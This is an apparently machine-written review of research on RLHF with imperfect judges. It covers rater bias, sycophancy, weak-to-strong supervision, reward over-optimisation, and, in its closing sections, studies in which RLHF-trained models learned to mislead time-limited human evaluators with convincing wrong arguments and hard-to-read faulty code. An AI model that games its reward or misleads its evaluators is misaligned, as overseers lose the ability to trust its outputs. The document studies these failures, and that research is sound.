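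Judges can share an error without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might shift what judges prefer, for instance towards replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and report no experiment. Such effects average out if they vary around a stable preference, but they remain if they push in one direction for long enough, even when the judges work independently.

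Correlation between judges' errors is a separate problem because it makes each extra judge less informative. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, k judges are only as informative as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are about as informative as ten independent ones.

Researchers call some errors systematic even though judges don't share them in this sense. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, defines "systematic shift noise" as misstating the strength of a preference by one level, up or down with equal probability. These errors have no overall direction, so they should mostly average out.

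In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the effect of a shared bias when unlimited data has removed random error. The bias they study is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. If judges choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are above zero.

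Counting which answer wins more pairs can therefore mislead. Suppose judges compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. In nine pairs, 60% prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The log-odds for the agreeing answer are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, which averages about −0.09. The corrections therefore score slightly higher on average, even though the agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs.

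To look for this bias in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers did not trace this preference to particular labels, so part of it may come from pretraining.

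### Pooling over similar examples

The calculations so far assume that many judges vote on each pair. Developers usually collect only one or a few labels per pair, so a reward model has to average over similar pairs instead. Suppose a thousand pairs each contain one program with nested loops and one without, and each pair has a single label with a 30% chance of being wrong. If a network can detect nested loops, training it on these labels can work like counting a thousand votes on whether nested loops are bad.

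Averaging removes the judges' mistakes only if the network groups the pairs by the feature that matters, and that feature matters in about the same way in all of them. Nested loops are harmless on short lists, for example, so grouping those cases with long lists would make the loops' effect harder to learn. The most demanding condition is that the mistakes must be unrelated to anything else the network can recognise, so whether a mistake is random depends on the learner as well as the judge. Suppose judges go wrong only when the slower program is tidy, and most slow programs are untidy. A network that cannot recognise tidiness averages over all the pairs and learns that slow programs are worse, but a more capable network can learn exactly when judges go wrong and predict their mistakes.

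Pooling also makes it unwise to keep only the comparisons on which judges agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with the full range of agreement produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement. This may be because unanimous comparisons tend to be easy, so the model learns only obvious differences from them.

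### Small models as stand-ins for incompetent judges

Researchers can study judges' mistakes without hiring people by using a small language model as the judge. In weak-to-strong training, they train a small model on gold labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on gold labels to estimate the best attainable result. The performance gap is the difference between the small model's accuracy and the copy's, and a student that merely imitates the small model recovers none of it.

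*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size.

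Reward modelling gave the worst results. The small model learned from half of a set of human comparisons used to train ChatGPT, then labelled the other half, and the student learned from those labels. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap between the small model and the gold-trained copy, and almost never more than 20%. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the gold-trained copy 75%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would be right 61.5% of the time.

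Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its basic form will probably scale poorly to models that surpass their human judges. They could not explain why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks. The gold labels for reward modelling were people's choices, so the experiment measured how well the student models recovered human preferences, including any mistakes in them. They also did not train a policy on the resulting reward models.

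When the small model was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the small model's errors. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires gold labels. With unlimited labels from the small model and a perfect fit to them, the student would reproduce the small model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training the stronger model for too long.

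Training the student to predict the text of the compared answers, without the preferences, recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap in reward modelling. Combined with ideal stopping, this brought the total to 30% or 40%. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

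They also tested whether the kind of mistake matters. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its verdicts exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

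In another experiment, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and was only about 5% even with the extra loss term. However, the labels from Internal Coherence Maximization showed that mistakes a student can learn are not always worse than random ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared students' answers with their supervisors' across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. When the supervisor got a question wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got it right, the student was right 72% of the time, so it avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes that it had the ability to avoid. Students gained more when their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, even after the researchers controlled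 for the difference in accuracy.

The same study found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A panel of capable model judges may therefore cancel out fewer errors than developers hope.

A more accurate supervisor is not necessarily a better teacher. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, a much simpler case than a fully trained language model. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the supervisor's largest errors are of a kind the student can represent.

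Comparing supervisors with one another cannot show which case applies. If they are all off by the same amount, their labels are identical to those accurate supervisors would give if the truth differed by that amount. Gold labels can be used to distinguish these two situations. The number of gold labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation.

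Shared mistakes also limit methods that rely on agreement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a student on labels from several weak models and lets it learn how much weight to give each, starting with examples on which they all agree. The student typically gave the most weight to the best weak model. But if all the weak models made the same mistake, the student would learn from it in the first stage as if it were a reliable label.

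### When the dataset changes

A reward model also has to score outputs unlike those its judges saw. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak-to-strong reward models can do this. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to supervise another Qwen model with 8 billion. They trained each larger model on one of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, then tested it on that dataset and the other two of the same kind.

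The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. For comparison, the last row gives the large model's accuracy when its gold labels came from the same dataset as the test.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
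| Large model, gold HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, gold labels from the test's own dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student improved on its supervisor everywhere, but on Anthropic Helpful it barely beat chance. Le and colleagues conclude that a student can succeed on the training dataset and still fail elsewhere. Among ordinary students that beat their supervisors on the training dataset, the lead was smaller on the new dataset in 7 of 18 comparisons and disappeared in one of those 7. Ordinary students still beat their supervisors in 22 of all 24 tests on new datasets. The larger problem was that both student and supervisor could perform far worse than a model trained on gold labels from the new dataset.

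The weak labels caused a small part of that shortfall. Averaged over all the tests on new datasets, ordinary students trailed the large model trained on the new dataset's gold labels by 6.4 percentage points. A large model trained on the original dataset's gold labels would still have trailed by 5.2 points, so replacing the small supervisor with a perfect one would have closed only 1.2 points of the gap.

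Some of the remainder may reflect real differences in what the datasets reward. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features of the pretrained model with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and compares the two networks' internal activity as they read each answer. It then minimises

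loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference in activity

The best setting they tried was a weak penalty, with λ = 0.0001. Stronger penalties generally did worse because they left the student less room to learn the preferences.

Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.4 points, and the part due to weak labels from 1.2 to 0.2. This fits the view that the pretrained model already has much of the understanding and that training on poor labels can damage it. But anchoring is only a partial remedy, and it still left the Qwen student that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 with 56.8% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. They also acknowledge that their datasets differ in too many ways to show that drift in the network's internal activity causes the failures.

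*Trust Functions* (2026) also treats a change of data as especially dangerous for weak-to-strong training, citing earlier work in which confidently wrong labels could completely destabilise a student's learning. The score gap helps explain this, because a judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer pulls the gap towards −4.60, while one who is 60% sure pulls it only towards −0.41.

### Why a gap recovered can exceed 1,000%

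Some of the figures that Le and colleagues report for the performance gap recovered look absurd. One Qwen student, trained with the extra confidence term on the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. Its supervisor was right on 87.97% of the test pairs, the gold-trained copy on 88.05% and the student on 89.20%, so the calculation is

(89.20 − 87.97)/(88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23/0.08 = 15.375

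The student's gain was small, but it was far larger than the gap, which was 0.08 percentage points, or about one of the test's 1,222 pairs. Accuracy varied by about half a point between training runs, several times the gap. If the gold-trained copy had scored 87.95% instead, the same student would have recovered −6,150% of the gap.

A figure somewhat above 100% can be real, because the gold-trained copy is not an upper limit. The supervisor may know things that the copy did not learn, and Goel and colleagues found that students pick up some of this knowledge. When the gap is tiny, though, the plain difference in accuracy is much more informative than the percentage. Even for the Llama students, whose gaps were two to five points, the share recovered through ordinary training ranged from 32% to 146%. These figures are higher than the 10% that was usual in 2023, but they don't show that reward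 models have become better at overcoming poor labels, because the gaps are too small and the models and data too different.

### Would people's mistakes behave like a small model's?

Weak-to-strong experiments may be too optimistic, because people's mistakes may be easier for a student to copy than a small model's. A small model goes wrong mainly because it lacks ability, and the student has had no special practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including popular misconceptions and the arguments for them. The experiments may also be too optimistic because much of what the students needed to know had probably appeared in their pretraining text, which may not cover abilities that no human has.

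But people also make careless mistakes, which should average out. Labels from a crowd of hurried but well-informed judges could therefore train a better reward model than equally accurate labels from a small model.

The missing experiment with human judges could measure this by adding two sets of labels for the same comparisons. One would come from a small model that is right as often as the people are, and the other would be gold labels with enough flipped at random to match that accuracy. Researchers would train the same pretrained model on each set, then measure on new comparisons how often each reward model is right and how often it repeats its judges' mistakes.

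They could also measure how far the people's mistakes overlap with the small model's, using a measure that Goel and colleagues call error consistency. It applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to the share of comparisons that two judges both get right or both get wrong. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, that share would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If the share is 79% instead, their error consistency is 0.5. A low value would show that people and small models fail on different comparisons, but only comparing the trained reward models could show whose failures do more damage.

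If human labels and small-model labels produced equally good reward models that repeated their judges' mistakes equally often, the weak-to-strong results would probably carry over to people of similar skill. If the human labels produced worse reward models, the existing results would overstate what incompetent judges can achieve. Repeating the test with more labels each time would separate random mistakes from shared ones, because only the random ones should average out. Burns and colleagues suggested a version of the test in which third graders would judge the strongest models.

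## What changes when the compared answers come from capable models

Preference training changes in three ways as models become more capable. Their answers are better, so a judge may have to choose between two good ones. The remaining faults are harder to see. And as training improves the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, which would cause problems even if the judge never made a mistake.

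### Learning from the difference between two answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a preference pair can improve a model even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating it would be useless or harmful. The paper argues that the difference between the two answers can teach a model more than the quality of either.

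They removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B from a public set of preference pairs, then used the remaining pairs to train Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model than any that had written the remaining answers. Training it to imitate the preferred answers cut its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it on the same pairs with DPO instead, which needs no separate reward model, raised the average to 64.5. The gain is small, but it came from pairs whose preferred answers made the model worse when it imitated them.

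A simpler test measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. The table shows how many it wrote afterwards.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers have 3 headings | 6.1 |

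After DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but not when to stop. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk when judges have a slight bias. If they slightly prefer confident answers, for example, training could produce answers far more confident than any the judges compared.

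Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at full scale against Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat assistants. In that recipe, large models answer about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, which costs about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but took one answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

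Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, but it was much better than the 8B model at competition maths, so some of the gain may have come from training on a stronger model's answers. Pairs from two Llama models give cleaner evidence. The Llama model that wrote the preferred answers scored 75.7 on school maths problems, slightly below the 8B model's 76.0, yet training on these pairs raised the 8B model's score to 81.5.

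The researchers labeled these pairs by model size, preferring the larger model's answer, and this worked well without a judge. When they asked GPT-4o to label the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The labels still had to be right more often than not. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.9 to 64.3 after training on pairs in which its own answers were preferred to those of a 3B model from the same family, and fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the preferences.

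The results therefore show that crude labels can be enough if they are right on average, but not that an incompetent judge would produce such labels. They also don't show whether a separate reward model, trained on weak models' answers, would correctly score a stronger policy's answers. Geng and colleagues did not test their suggestion that people might one day train superhuman models by labelling human-level outputs, which people can understand.

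### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each example is a list of random numbers, and a flat boundary separates examples with different labels. Each classifier has a direction perpendicular to its boundary, and its error rate is the angle between that direction and the correct one, divided by 180°. A student that is right 80% of the time is therefore 36° off, and two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° off.

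Both teachers label each example. Training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable, so examples on which they agree have no effect. On average, the student moves in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and the worse teacher, scaled to length one. The part of v that points along θ* is

cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279

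This is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. If α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, training helps at first when

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the errors in v align with the student's errors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers can improve the student.

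The length of training also matters. If none of the three models' errors overlap, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to only about 80.2% and then declines. With unlimited training, it approaches 57%, which is lower than either teacher's accuracy.

An error that both teachers make to the same degree cancels out of v. The harmful errors are those that the student already makes and that the better teacher makes more than the worse one. Convincing but wrong arguments could be such an error if stronger models produce them more often. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are drawn at random, so this pattern is unlikely there, but errors in real models need not be random.

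### Pairs of very good answers

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference has to be by building a dataset from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Training results improved as the gap between the two models' average scores widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less once they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

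Two of the 21 datasets made the 8B model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred answers, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. All three of these models were much stronger than the 8B model, and DPO made the 8B model less likely to write either answer in a pair. The researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour. They do not know what makes a pair useful apart from the size of the difference between its answers.

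Answers to reasoning problems can differ in their steps as well as in their conclusions. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, took solutions by one 4B model to 3,500 maths problems and made four sets of pairs:

- right preferred to wrong
- right preferred to right
- wrong preferred to wrong
- wrong preferred to right

Training an 8B model with DPO on each set of preference pairs raised its maths accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but accuracy rose even when the model was trained to prefer the wrong ones. Reversing every label therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

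Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learned was about the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. In a separate experiment, they had a model judge rate solutions for qualities such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in one of these ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Part of the gain in the experiment with right and wrong answers may still come from DPO on maths solutions in general, regardless of which solution in each pair is preferred. The result is mildly encouraging for judges who cannot check a final answer, if they can recognise sound reasoning.

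### Faults that are harder to see

A judge has to find the faults in an answer by reading it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge's success depends on which model wrote the answer. Fifteen language models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, then each judged solutions by all 15 without a reference answer.

Judges caught fewer errors when stronger models wrote the answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Harder questions do not explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once.

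Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looked sound. But correct answers were slightly easier to recognise when they came from stronger models.

More capable models also make fewer mistakes, which further reduces how much a reward model can learn about correctness from the labels. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and that two answers to the same question are right or wrong independently. Exactly one answer is right in 48% of the weaker model's pairs but in only 9.5% of the stronger model's. If a judge notices 68% of the weaker model's errors and 17% of the stronger model's, the judge can use a noticed error to choose between answers in about one pair in three for the weaker model and one in 60 for the stronger. Most of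 the other choices depend on tone, length or chance. This does no harm when both answers are right, but the reward model then learns mainly about tone and length.

Zhou and colleagues discarded answers that a judge marked wrong and measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were. GPT-4o improved accuracy more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did when the answers came from weak and middling models. When the answers came from strong models, the difference between the judges shrank, and neither improved accuracy by much.

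*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from very difficult maths. Three leading models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and human annotators checked both. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get equal shares, so on those problems the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. A judge can therefore be useful without being stronger than the author, although the comparison does not show how many errors the judge missed.

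### Human-written and model-written legal solutions

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judge could replace one of several human graders in law, where graders often disagree. The study used three solutions to each of 15 German exam cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three graders marked each solution out of 100 without knowing its source. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 24 points on average.

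The model judges used the same marking scheme and had a reference solution. To test a judge, the researchers left out each of the five graders in turn and compared how often the judge's marks and the absent grader's marks were closer to those of the other four. Because model judges are cheaper, the test allowed the judge to be closer up to 15 percentage points less often than the grader. A judge counted as beating a grader if the data showed with statistical confidence that it stayed within this margin, and it passed if it beat at least half of the graders.

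The table gives the share of graders each judge won against and how far each judge's marks were above or below the human average.

| Judge | Wins, human-written | Wins, model-written | Marks above average, human-written | Marks above average, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
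| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two judges passed when grading human-written solutions, but none did when grading model-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B graded human-written solutions leniently and model-written ones much more leniently. GPT-5.4-mini, the study's main judge, was not lenient on average, but its marks correlated less with human marks on model-written solutions (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76). Noisier human marks do not explain this drop, because the human graders agreed with one another about as well on model-written solutions as on those by people working without AI.

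The study is too small to settle the question. It had 30 human-written solutions but only 15 model-written ones, which makes it harder for a judge to beat a grader with statistical confidence on the model-written set. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.00 even though its marks were closer than those of two of the five graders more often than not. Each of those two comparisons covered only nine solutions. With five graders, a single win changes the score by 0.20, and no judge's confidence interval was entirely above the pass mark.

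The comparison is not a clean test of what happens as authors become more capable, because half of the "human-written" solutions came from people using AI, and the model-written ones came from both weak and strong models. Nagl and colleagues describe the graders as roughly at the level of law students around their first state examination, so the test does not show that a model could replace a senior lawyer. Developers should still check a judge on the kind of answers it will grade, because a judge tested only on the human-written solutions here would have looked better than it was on the model-written ones.

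### When the policy leaves the reward model's data behind

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model's judges saw. After some point, the reward model's score may keep rising while the answers' true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

This can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose readers value an answer with h headings at 12h − h² points, so six headings are best. Two headings are worth 20 points and three are worth 27. A reward model trained only on comparisons between such answers may learn that each extra heading is worth seven points, which fits its data perfectly. It would then give 573 points to an answer with 81 headings, whose true value is −5,589.

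*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that DPO and similar methods learn from the starting model's answers, which may be very different from those the trained policy produces. The paper finds that these methods do little to restrain a policy that has moved far from the starting model.

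One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy trains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this with the original labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting adds no judgements about kinds of answers missing from the data, so if the policy starts writing such answers, they need new labels.

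### Expert feedback on fresh answers

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much developers can achieve with a small number of expert judgements spread throughout training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for the experts. They wrote a detailed critique of each answer and gave the answer a score out of 100.

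Training directly on the experts' scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the best attainable and then measured how much of them other methods recovered. However, the direct training needed on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, and the policy's answers eventually became repetitive.

In the simplest alternative, a copy of the untrained policy model graded the answers using the expert's instructions. The policy improved at first but over-optimised within a few hundred steps. At its peak, before the decline, it had recovered only 8% of the gap for stories (about three points) and 39% for research plans (about seven points). The copy's scores correlated with the expert's before training, so they were useful at first.

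Better instructions helped the weak grader only to a limited extent. The researchers had a strong model compare the expert's critiques with the weak grader's and write a rubric for the weak grader to follow. With repeated updates, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories. For research plans, they recovered about 35%, no better than the weak grader's original instructions. After the policy had trained against one rubric, a new rubric rarely brought the grader back into close agreement with the expert.

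Changing the grader itself worked much better. The method has four steps:

1. The expert critiques and scores answers from the untrained policy, and the grader learns to write the same critiques and scores.
2. The policy trains against the grader for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert critiques and scores fresh answers from the changed policy.
4. The grader learns from these as well, and training continues from step 2.

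For stories, this closed the whole gap with a third as many expert judgements as direct training, and about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer. For research plans, it closed the whole gap with a tenth as many.

To test whether the fresh answers mattered, Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing policy from its untrained state against graders saved from different rounds. Training against the second- or third-round grader recovered the whole gap, but training against the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained policy's answers, did not. The graders agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the starting policy's, but after several hundred training steps the later graders agreed with the expert more closely than the first did. The later graders had also learned from more of the expert's judgements, so some of their advantage may come from the extra data.

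### Why written feedback held up better

Ye and Benton also trained a more conventional reward model, which learned to predict the expert's score for each story from the same number of examples but never saw the critiques. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. A grader that learned from the critiques without the expert's scores did as well as one that learned from both.

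A critique can identify a specific flaw in a story, such as an incoherent ending, that a score of 55 does not reveal. If the weak stories in the data also happen to be short, a reward model trained on scores may learn to reward length instead. An ordinary preference label contains even less information than a score. But the conventional reward model also gave its score directly, whereas the other graders wrote out their reasoning first, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of learning from critiques from the benefit of reasoning before scoring.

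The researchers also looked for a way to predict over-optimisation. If a training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far the reward model scores it above the average for its prompt, then

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × reward model's score above average)

where η is the size of the step. The average is positive when the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so any positive correlation should produce an improvement. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. The formula describes small steps, and Ye and Benton suggest that it misses sudden failures, such as answers that become incoherent or extremely long. A reward model's agreement with an expert at the start of training is therefore useful for comparing similar reward models, but it does not guarantee that training will go well.

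These results come from two tasks and one or two training runs per method. The story-writing runs also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have sped up over-optimisation. A language model's scores stood in for true quality, which is a simplification for something as subjective as a short story.

The expert was also much stronger than the policy throughout, so it could still assess the new answers as they improved. Ye and Benton designed the experiment for situations in which people can judge the work well but only have time to judge a little of it. It shows how to make the most of those few competent judgements, but it doesn't show how to do without them.

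Fresh labels keep a reward model consistent with its judge, but they do not make the judge better at evaluating an improving policy. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that if Qwen2.5-72B judged a policy that improved from the level of Llama-3.1-8B to that of Qwen3-32B, the share of wrong maths solutions the judge accepted would rise from about a third to more than four fifths, even if the policy never learned to mislead it. Each round of retraining would then teach the reward model to accept those wrong solutions too.

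## Does training against a judge teach a model to be right or to convince?

A policy can also learn to mislead its judge, because it can earn approval either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), the experiment researchers usually cite on this, found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed, but a later examination of its code has cast doubt on how much the result shows.

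### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- the true reward, which is whether an output is correct
- the human reward, which is whether a person with limited time considers it correct
- the proxy reward, which is the automatic score that the policy trains on

Some faults in the proxy do little harm because people notice and reject the bad outputs that result. The researchers were interested in faults the proxy learned from people, since a policy that exploits them may fool people too.

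In their reading task, each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

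For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models as proxies. The task-specific model learned from 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on answers and arguments, taken from an earlier study of debate. The general model learned from 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. Judges in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Individual judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as with other judges' verdicts (0.63). Program B, which is slow only on long lists, would probably have earned the full reward.

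The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For reading, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Fooling a judge is most likely to be easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, as the three-minute one was.

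The table shows how the judges' verdicts changed. The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
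| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training with the task-specific reward model, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness as a fall of 1.8 points. This is enough to work out where the extra approval went. Let R, W and M be the changes in the shares of outputs that were right and approved, wrong and approved, and right but rejected. Then

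R + W = 9.4 (approval)

M + W = 7.4 (judges' errors)

R + M = −1.8 (correctness)

The solution is R = 0.1, W = 9.3 and M = −1.9. Almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

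The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented looked more relevant. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for first. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test that its judge wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but judges easily found its error because the code was clearly laid out.

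Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled judges far less than after training on the proxies, which suggests that training on the proxies had made the outputs more misleading. Despite the gain in correctness, approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the answer, so training did not reward better explanations, and unconvinced judges often said they were unsure.

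### What the reward model could not see

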